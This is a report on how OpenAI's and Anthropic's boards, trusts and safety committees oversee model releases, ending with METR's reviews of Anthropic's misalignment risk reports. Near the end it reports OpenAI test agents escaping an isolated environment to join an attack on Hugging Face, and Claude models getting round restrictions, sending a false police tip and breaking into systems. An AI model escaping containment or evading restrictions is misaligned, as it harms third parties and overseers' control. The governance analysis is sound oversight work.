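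In April 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a set of principles. In it, OpenAI declared that its main duty was to humanity and promised that if another careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. Despite its name, the Charter was a statement of intent, and OpenAI was legally bound by its certificate of incorporation instead. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics, finds little public sign of how OpenAI now regards the promise to stop and help.

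Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer and had reportedly committed about $13 billion by 2023.

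### Why the board could not keep Sam Altman out

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They had the legal right to dismiss him, and they said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Of the four directors who voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

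In a 2024 interview, Toner said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Other senior people also had doubts. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Sutskever's testimony at a 2026 trial that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

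An outside law firm reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. It found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. If Toner's account is right, the board had been unable to rely on what the chief executive told it since well before the dismissal.

The directors also handled the announcement badly. They gave Microsoft only a few minutes' warning and told the staff almost nothing about their reasons. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and made clear that their colleagues could follow. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Gioino. They and Sutskever signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back.

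The staff also had a financial reason to sign. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Suppose an employee with shares could earn the same salary at Microsoft. If the letter worked, she could stay and sell her shares. If most of her colleagues left, her shares would be worth very little and she would do better to leave too. Signing was therefore the safer choice for anyone who expected the others to sign, whatever they thought of Altman. Many employees probably also trusted him, or resented a decision that nobody had explained.

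The board could fire the chief executive, but it could not stop the people who built the models from leaving. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers, so a team that moved there could have continued much of the same work. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". That might have been true if the work had stopped, but if the same people had resumed it at Microsoft, no nonprofit would have had any power over it. The directors therefore had a reason to give in even if they cared only about the mission.

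### The agreements of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. Investors wanted something simpler than the capped-profit company, and part of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank came to depend on a restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was already reviewing OpenAI's plans, and a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, to step in. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. That month OpenAI told Bonta, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about the company's commitment to its founding principles.

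OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns, and the Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares in place of its claim to everything above the caps.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the fullest public record of the terms. The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the power to remove the company's directors and the sole power to appoint them. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep this control even if it sold its whole 26 per cent stake. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new share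 that carry a vote for directors. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The company's managers would find these protections hard to remove, but the Foundation's own board can give them up. Most of them last only while the Foundation holds the Class N shares, which its board may relinquish at any time. The Foundation would normally have to give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to the loss of its right to appoint directors. Attorney General Bonta could use that time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would presumably have to go to court to block a change.

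#### What the attorneys general can enforce

California can take a breach of the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. Foundation leaders must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company four times a year. As Delaware's attorney general, Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice describes as "all of humanity". OpenAI must also give her advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

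An attorney general could easily prove that the Foundation had missed the deadline for appointing a director. Proving that directors had thought about profit when they approved a model would be much harder, because a court would need evidence of what they discussed and why they voted as they did. OpenAI also has not published its definition of a safety and security issue, which the coalition Not For Private Gain criticizes. The coalition asks, for example, whether the safety committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

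California also has an interest in OpenAI's success. The memorandum opens with praise for the company for creating thousands of jobs and adding more than a billion dollars a year to the state's economy, and OpenAI's first promise in it is to keep its headquarters in California. Bonta's office hasn't necessarily gone easy on OpenAI, and is now investigating it. But an attorney general who wanted to stop a profitable release would have to consider the effect on the state's economy.

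### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The table compares this board with the one that dismissed Altman.

| | November 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit directors | 6 | 11 |
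| Directors who worked for the company | 3 | 1 |
| Directors also on a separate company board | None (no such board) | 9 |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Profits above investors' caps | About 26 per cent of the shares |
| Legal safeguards | General charity law | Charity law and agreements with two states |

The board has become more independent by one measure, because Altman is now the only director who works for the company. But the Foundation appoints the company's directors, and nine of the eleven people who vote on those appointments sit on the company's board themselves. The visiting committees of the county asylums also had to judge their own work.

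The nine directors have duties to both organisations and must take annual training in how to put the mission first. The company's own chief compliance officer helps to give this training. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. The two who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the restructuring, lists other conflicts, including OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares. The *Report Card* calls this part of a pattern of self-dealing, but a conflict of interest does not show that a deal was bad for OpenAI.

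Even a director with no outside interests would have a financial reason to hesitate before stopping a release. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. If halting an important model cut the company's value by 5 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, ten times the $1 billion minimum it planned to spend in its first year of large-scale grants.

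### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, two weeks after the two leaders of the company's long-term safety team resigned. Altman was one of its first four members, along with Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the board. The committee had ninety days to review the company's safety practices and advise the board, so Altman was helping to judge a company he ran. He left the committee that September. Kolter took over as chair, and the board gave the committee the power to delay releases.

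The attorneys general then centred their agreements on this committee. It belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety across the whole organisation, including how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

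It is unclear whether OpenAI can release a model if the committee does nothing. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a group of staff assesses each model, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release. On that description, a release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. But the California memorandum promises the committee an "effective approval right", which suggests that no release goes ahead until the committee agrees. A contract between the Foundation and the company should settle this, but OpenAI has not published it or the 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's powers.

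#### Information and staff

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are sent about safety. He has better access than most outside overseers, but he still depends on managers to keep the directors informed. The directors of 2023 had full voting seats, and by Toner's account they still learned about ChatGPT from social media.

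The committee's members all serve part-time, and Kolter also runs a university department. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation, which has hired people to make grants, employs anyone to help them oversee the company. When a lawyer at the 2026 trial asked Taylor whether the Foundation had staff working on AI safety research, he answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

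The Foundation could probably fix this without anyone's permission. Under the memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board has either not asked for more help with oversight or asked without telling the public.

#### What Paul Christiano adds

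Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, until 2021. He helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, later founded a research nonprofit, and tested advanced models for the US government. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are good enough. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and, like Kolter, is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

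The 2025 terms also gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who served only on its own board, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The *Report Card* suggests the appointment was a publicity move, since OpenAI was then under heavy criticism for a serious safety failure. That may explain the timing, but the committee did gain someone who can question OpenAI's researchers as an expert. Christiano also kept his government post, but he now recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government has lost some of his expertise.

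The appointment does not change who holds the majority on the committee. In late 2025, three of its four members also sat on the company's board. If they have all stayed, those three still outnumber Kolter and Christiano.

### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

The committee has delayed models, but it is not publicly known to have blocked one permanently. In November 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever intervened, because its proceedings were confidential. The following May, he had to answer under oath. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that requests for more data had delayed others, and that the committee had met no resistance.

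This is evidence that the committee does more than hold meetings. It would be stronger if Kolter had named the models or explained what OpenAI changed before releasing them, because his description fits both a two-day delay to finish a test and a two-month delay over a dangerous flaw.

The best-known delay came after his testimony, on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised security concerns, and that the head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The article does not mention the committee. The committee may have been involved, or OpenAI's managers may have decided on their own to wait.

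The worst failure of the year came before any release, in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. About 700 of them took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and restarted the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

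The committee's remit includes development, so it could presumably have intervened. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee the investigation. In November, OpenAI began admitting outside assessors, who may find things that part-time directors would miss.

### Did the nonprofit lose control?

Critics think the nonprofit's control is mostly formal. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it was "illusory", since nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. Steven Molo, a lawyer for OpenAI's estranged co-founder Elon Musk, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal. Critics also object that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement.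 Jesse Fried told Gioino that this change was "not that consequential", though he doubts that the new board is any more restrained than the old one.

OpenAI argues that the nonprofit would have had little to control without investors' money. Altman argued in court that only a for-profit structure could raise what OpenAI needed (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The Foundation adds that it still controls the company and that the attorneys general helped to strengthen its governance. Some critics partly agree. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to its charitable mission.

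Weissman's claim is now too strong, since Kolter testified that the committee has held up releases. OpenAI is right that the board's legal position is firmer than in 2023, because the rule about ignoring shareholders' interests is explicit and two states can go to court over it. But the agreements do nothing about the pressures that defeated the board in 2023. The staff still own shares and could still leave together. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but it kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025).

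The committee may still succeed where the old board failed, because employees who would resign over the loss of a popular chief executive are unlikely to resign over a month's delay to a model, especially if some of them wanted the delay. A long halt to a model that OpenAI urgently needed to sell would be a harder test.

### Lawsuits and the share listing

Musk's lawsuit was the most direct legal challenge to OpenAI's change of structure. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. Fortune (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, and that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. The jury did not consider whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

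State officials have also become more active. By June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). California later opened its own investigation into the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing a few days before news of the 42-state investigation broke, and it now plans to go public in 2027. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that sales were about 20 per cent below the company's targets and that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the valuation it wanted. The more OpenAI needs revenue, the more it would gain by releasing a model that the committee wanted to hold back.

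The 2025 terms do not appear to have changed. In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's certificate of incorporation since the restructuring and no step that would have required notice to California. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's contractual rights will remain in force if it goes public. Fried expects pressure on both if investors dislike the structure. He told Gioino it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI then asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

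## Can Anthropic's trust hold the company to its purpose?

Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's trustees can't halt the release of a model. They choose most of the company's directors and rely on them to hold it to its purpose. This avoids the most obvious weakness at OpenAI, because the trustees are separate from the board and own no shares in Anthropic. But the trust took almost three years to fill a majority of the board's seats, and lost that majority within weeks when a director resigned. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven founders have also held just over half of the general shareholder vote.

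### From trustees to directors

A trust normally exists for the benefit of particular people, such as someone's grandchildren. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the company's trust as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage in order to achieve an aim. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, says the company created the trust to help ensure that it balances this purpose responsibly against its other goals.

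The trust has places for five trustees. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trust owns a single Class T share, which earns no money but lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. One of those four also needs a further approval, so the trustees can fill only three seats on their own authority, one short of a majority.

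The trustees also hear about some major decisions in advance. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, gives two examples from the company's certificate: handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the shares. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an older version of the certificate, says the trust had five calendar days to intervene before a transfer of shares carrying half the votes, which is long enough to call a meeting but very short for replacing directors. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, managers were also supposed to send the trustees the evidence behind the company's main safety decisions before acting on them.

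*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the listing documents expressly deny the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Their Class T share also has no vote on general shareholder matters.

Suppose the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release and the chief executive disagrees. They can advise him to wait. If he refuses, they can put their case to the four directors they elected, who could outvote the other three. Those directors owe their duties to the company, not the trustees, so they might side with the chief executive. The trustees could then replace them with people who would order a halt or dismiss him. Each step takes time, so the trustees have to learn of the danger early.

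OpenAI's committee can act much faster, but a halt could cost the OpenAI Foundation billions of dollars. An Anthropic trustee would lose nothing personally.

### Almost three years to reach a majority

Anthropic created the Class T shares in 2023, when it closed a funding round. The shares initially let the trust elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money.

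The trustees elected their first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. They added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026. By then the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. On 14 April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and its appointees became a majority of the board for the first time.

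Kreps resigned in May, less than seven weeks later. loops suggests that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October, so for more than four months the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The certificate then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the three directors elected by shareholders, so the trust's directors would have lost a vote that split the board between the two groups.

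No such fight is known to have taken place, and directors don't usually vote in blocs. The trustees were responsible for filling the empty seat, and the vacancy suggests that they did not think they urgently needed a majority.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's certificate required approval for certain matters from either the investors' director or 61 per cent of the board. Even a full set of trust directors, four out of seven, would have made up only 57 per cent, so they could not have approved these matters on their own. A private agreement listed the matters, so outsiders could not tell how important they were. loops found that Anthropic had dropped this rule from the certificate by October 2026.

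### The founders' share

Anthropic's listing closed on 20 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). The company now has five classes of share, with very different financial and voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 per cent of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
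| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can fill all three seats if they agree. Investors who bought shares in the listing have almost no say. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the filing's warning that they generally can't affect the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google together owned about 28 per cent of the company just after the listing, but have no general vote.

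Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. On those figures, the seven founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic but control half of the general vote. They would keep that control even if they gave away nearly all their shares.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' supervoting power is meant to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. In its filing, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This could help the trust too. If shareholders wanted Anthropic to start selling a dangerous model quickly, they could not elect directors who agreed with them, and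 the founders might well side with the trustees.

The founders' protection does much less good if the founders are the ones who want to go ahead. They also have far more money at stake than the trustees. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so a halt that cut the price by 5 per cent would cost each of them about $1 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would reduce each founder's loss to about $200 million.

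If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees could eventually become the strongest voters in the company. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and the trust to run it after that.

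After the Class F share disappears, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. An outsider could then replace only about a third of the board in any one year. But that change is far off, and it would not help the trustees if they fell out with the founders now.

### Who can overrule the trustees?

In 2023 Anthropic said the trust was an experiment and might need changing. Its account, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained more seats. Anthropic did not say how large the majority had to be, and AI Lab Watch based much of its case that the trust might be powerless on this omission.

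Later reports of an 85 per cent vote seem to come from the certificate of incorporation. The commentary *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause that required either large majorities of particular groups of investors or 85 per cent of all the general votes, excluding the trust's. But it reads the certificate as keeping the Class T shares in existence until the trust itself decided to convert them into ordinary shares. If that is right, the 85 per cent vote was needed in addition to the trustees' agreement.

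According to the commentary, this result "seems crazy". loops reached a similar view of the certificate Anthropic adopted in September 2026, which let shareholders convert the trust's share only with the trust's consent. The certificate gave shareholders no power to override the trustees, so any such power had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was still private.

Anthropic filed the agreement with its listing documents on 26 October, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among 33 exhibits. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is one commentator's summary of a long legal document, and the agreement's wording would decide any dispute. This reading is consistent with the new Class E shares, which Popular AI says let employees vote on "specified protections".

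If Mowshowitz is right, control of the kill switch that Fried and Reiter defended before the listing has passed from investors to the founders and staff. The trustees would now have to worry about them, and would have little reason to fear investors who had lost money. Employees may care more about safety than a pension fund does. But two of the founders are the company's chief executive and its president, and an overseer should not depend on the consent of the people it oversees.

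The employees' vote could be a real obstacle to the founders. Like OpenAI's staff in 2023, Anthropic's employees own valuable shares and might side with a popular chief executive, but they might not if many of them thought a model was unsafe. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their voting stock, so anyone who left for a rival in protest would also lose their vote.

The founders would need more than their 50.1 per cent to change the certificate. Under Delaware's general rules, directors have to propose an amendment before shareholders vote on it, so the founders would first need a majority of the board. A class of shares also votes separately on a change that would harm its special rights, so the trust could vote against any amendment that weakened its Class T share.

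KSL reports that even after the loss of that share, the directors would still have to follow the certificate's provisions on public benefit. But those provisions require directors to balance Anthropic's purpose against shareholders' interests, so a board that put profit first could usually say that it had weighed both.

### A different kind of trustee

The first five trustees were Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board; Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND research institute; and the heads of three charities, Kanika Bahl, Neil "Buddy" Shah and Zach Robinson. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, when he went to work for the US government. Two of the five places were then empty for more than a year. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in June 2025.

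Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is the only original member left. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined in the summer of 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). One place was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

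Anthropic still says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the current four made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

These appointments are defensible because the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and experience of running large institutions may be more useful for that than experience of testing models. Bernanke has led an institution that had to make unpopular decisions under political pressure. Stubbs is used to giving the government technical advice on secret programmes. But when a manager tells the trustees that a model's risks are low, somebody on their side has to know which questions to ask. That person could be an adviser they hire rather than a trustee. The board's safety and risk committee does not obviously provide that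 expertise, since its members are Narasimhan and Liddell.

In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee and former justice of California's Supreme Court, became an executive at Anthropic. He had joined the trust only that January. Trustees own no shares so that they have no financial reason to go easy on the company, but the hope of a senior job there would give them one. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did Anthropic any favours as a trustee. Still, his move shows his former colleagues that such a job is possible. A rule that made trustees wait two or three years before working for Anthropic would remove most of the temptation.

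A trustee can also move from overseeing the company to helping it without changing jobs. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it called the trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. In the same announcement, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, said his judgment "will make us better at anticipating and responding" to AI's effects on work. A trustee can give useful advice and still be independent, but after a year of giving it, he may find it harder to tell the company that it has ignored him.

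Daniela Amodei also sits on the board's nominating committee, which gets advance notice of new trustees. Stock exchange rules usually require members of such committees to be independent. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board, and KSL reports that the company used the exemption to put her on the committee. The committee doesn't choose the trustees, but Amodei, who is the company's president, can find out whom the trustees are considering in time to object privately.

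### The promise to stop

The biggest change to Anthropic's safety commitments came in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. In the first version, from 2023, the company had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In the new version, it no longer promised to stop if it would be stopping alone. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also introduced regular risk reports, one of which the outside evaluator METR later reviewed.

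Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *TIME* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while its competitors carried on. The company's position in its listing documents is similar. Mowshowitz interprets them to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Kaplan's argument may be right. If Anthropic stopped and nobody else did, others would still build the dangerous models, and a company that took safety seriously would have less influence over them. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Stopping was always going to be hardest when rivals were close behind, and a promise that lapses then does little to restrain the company at those times.

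This was the kind of costly commitment that the trust might have defended. The policy required Anthropic's board to consult the trustees about changes but did not give them a veto, and the directors they had chosen were not yet a majority. The trustees may have thought the revision sensible. Judging their part in it would require knowing what they advised and whether the board changed anything as a result. The Commissioners in Lunacy had a similar right to be consulted, without a veto, on asylum building plans.

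The trustees reportedly also played a part in the limited release of Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. This is better evidence than the policy revision, since the company held back a product that many customers would have paid for. It would be stronger still if the trustees had talked the managers out of a general release. If everyone at Anthropic already favoured caution, the trustees' agreement did not affect the decision.

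The same difficulty affects Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report, which contains commentary by the trustees. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to tell its stockholders at least every two years how it has pursued its purpose, and Anthropic went beyond this by letting the trustees comment. Like the Commissioners' remarks in the asylums' annual reports, the commentary will be most useful if the trustees name particular faults and Anthropic explains in the following year's report what it did about them.

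### What outsiders still can't see

Four days before Anthropic filed for its listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque because a body that could choose the board and block important decisions worked under undisclosed rules. Two weeks earlier, loops had made the same complaint and asked Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might affect which directors the trust could choose.

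Publishing the trust agreement answered much of this criticism. Investors and campaigners can now argue about the actual rules instead of guessing at them. Anthropic can also fairly say that its trust is more independent of the company than OpenAI's nonprofit board is, because the trustees choose one another, own no shares and do not sit on Anthropic's board.

The rules can't show how the trustees use their powers. The public has learned a little about OpenAI's committee from Zico Kolter's testimony, but no Anthropic trustee is known to have answered similar questions under oath. Outsiders would also need to know how much time the trustees spend on the work, whether they have their own staff, and whether worried employees can reach them without going through a manager. These things will matter more now that Anthropic has public shareholders and very large computing bills.

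Some of the missing information is basic. When Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Liddell was joining the board, it did not say who had elected him, so loops had to work out by elimination that it was the trust.

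## Can outside evaluators and the law see what a board cannot?

An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. The evaluator's staff work full time on technical questions that the developer's part-time directors and trustees have to ask managers about, but evaluators have no vote on what the company does. METR, a Californian nonprofit, is the best-known evaluator of frontier models. Its reviews of Anthropic are among the fullest public records of what an external evaluator gets to see.

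### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues in one section that misalignment, meaning AI systems acting in ways their developers did not intend, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to the report, the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they could not do much harm unnoticed. The misalignment Anthropic already knows about should do little damage. Severe hidden misalignment affecting everything a model did is "very unlikely", and if it existed, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

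Anthropic chose METR to review this section of its Risk Report, and Anthropic set the terms. METR is funded by donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free use of their models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

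The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July 2026 was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

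METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, the ability to do great harm, and safeguards that fail. With invented chances of 20 per cent, 1 per cent and 50 per cent, the overall risk is 0.1 per cent. If a later model is far more capable and the chance that it can do great harm rises to 50 per cent, the overall risk becomes 5 per cent, fifty times as high, even though the safeguards and training are no worse. METR's agreement is therefore little evidence about the models that came after July.

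METR also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report. These led its reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A shareholder or journalist who read only the published report could not have reached that view.

METR had previously agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while criticising the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research. The evidence included a staff survey in which, METR found, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model was not capable enough. In March, METR (2026) had disagreed with Anthropic mainly over how sensitive its alignment tests were.

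Nobody could make Anthropic act on these reviews, but it did revise some of its reports in response. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews, and led to changes in both Anthropic's report and METR's own. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

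### What Anthropic's own monitoring missed

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

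In one case in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times (October 2026).

Anthropic was already searching its records during those two months. PBS reported that the company reviewed about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three break-ins happened during cybersecurity exercises built by a partner company. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

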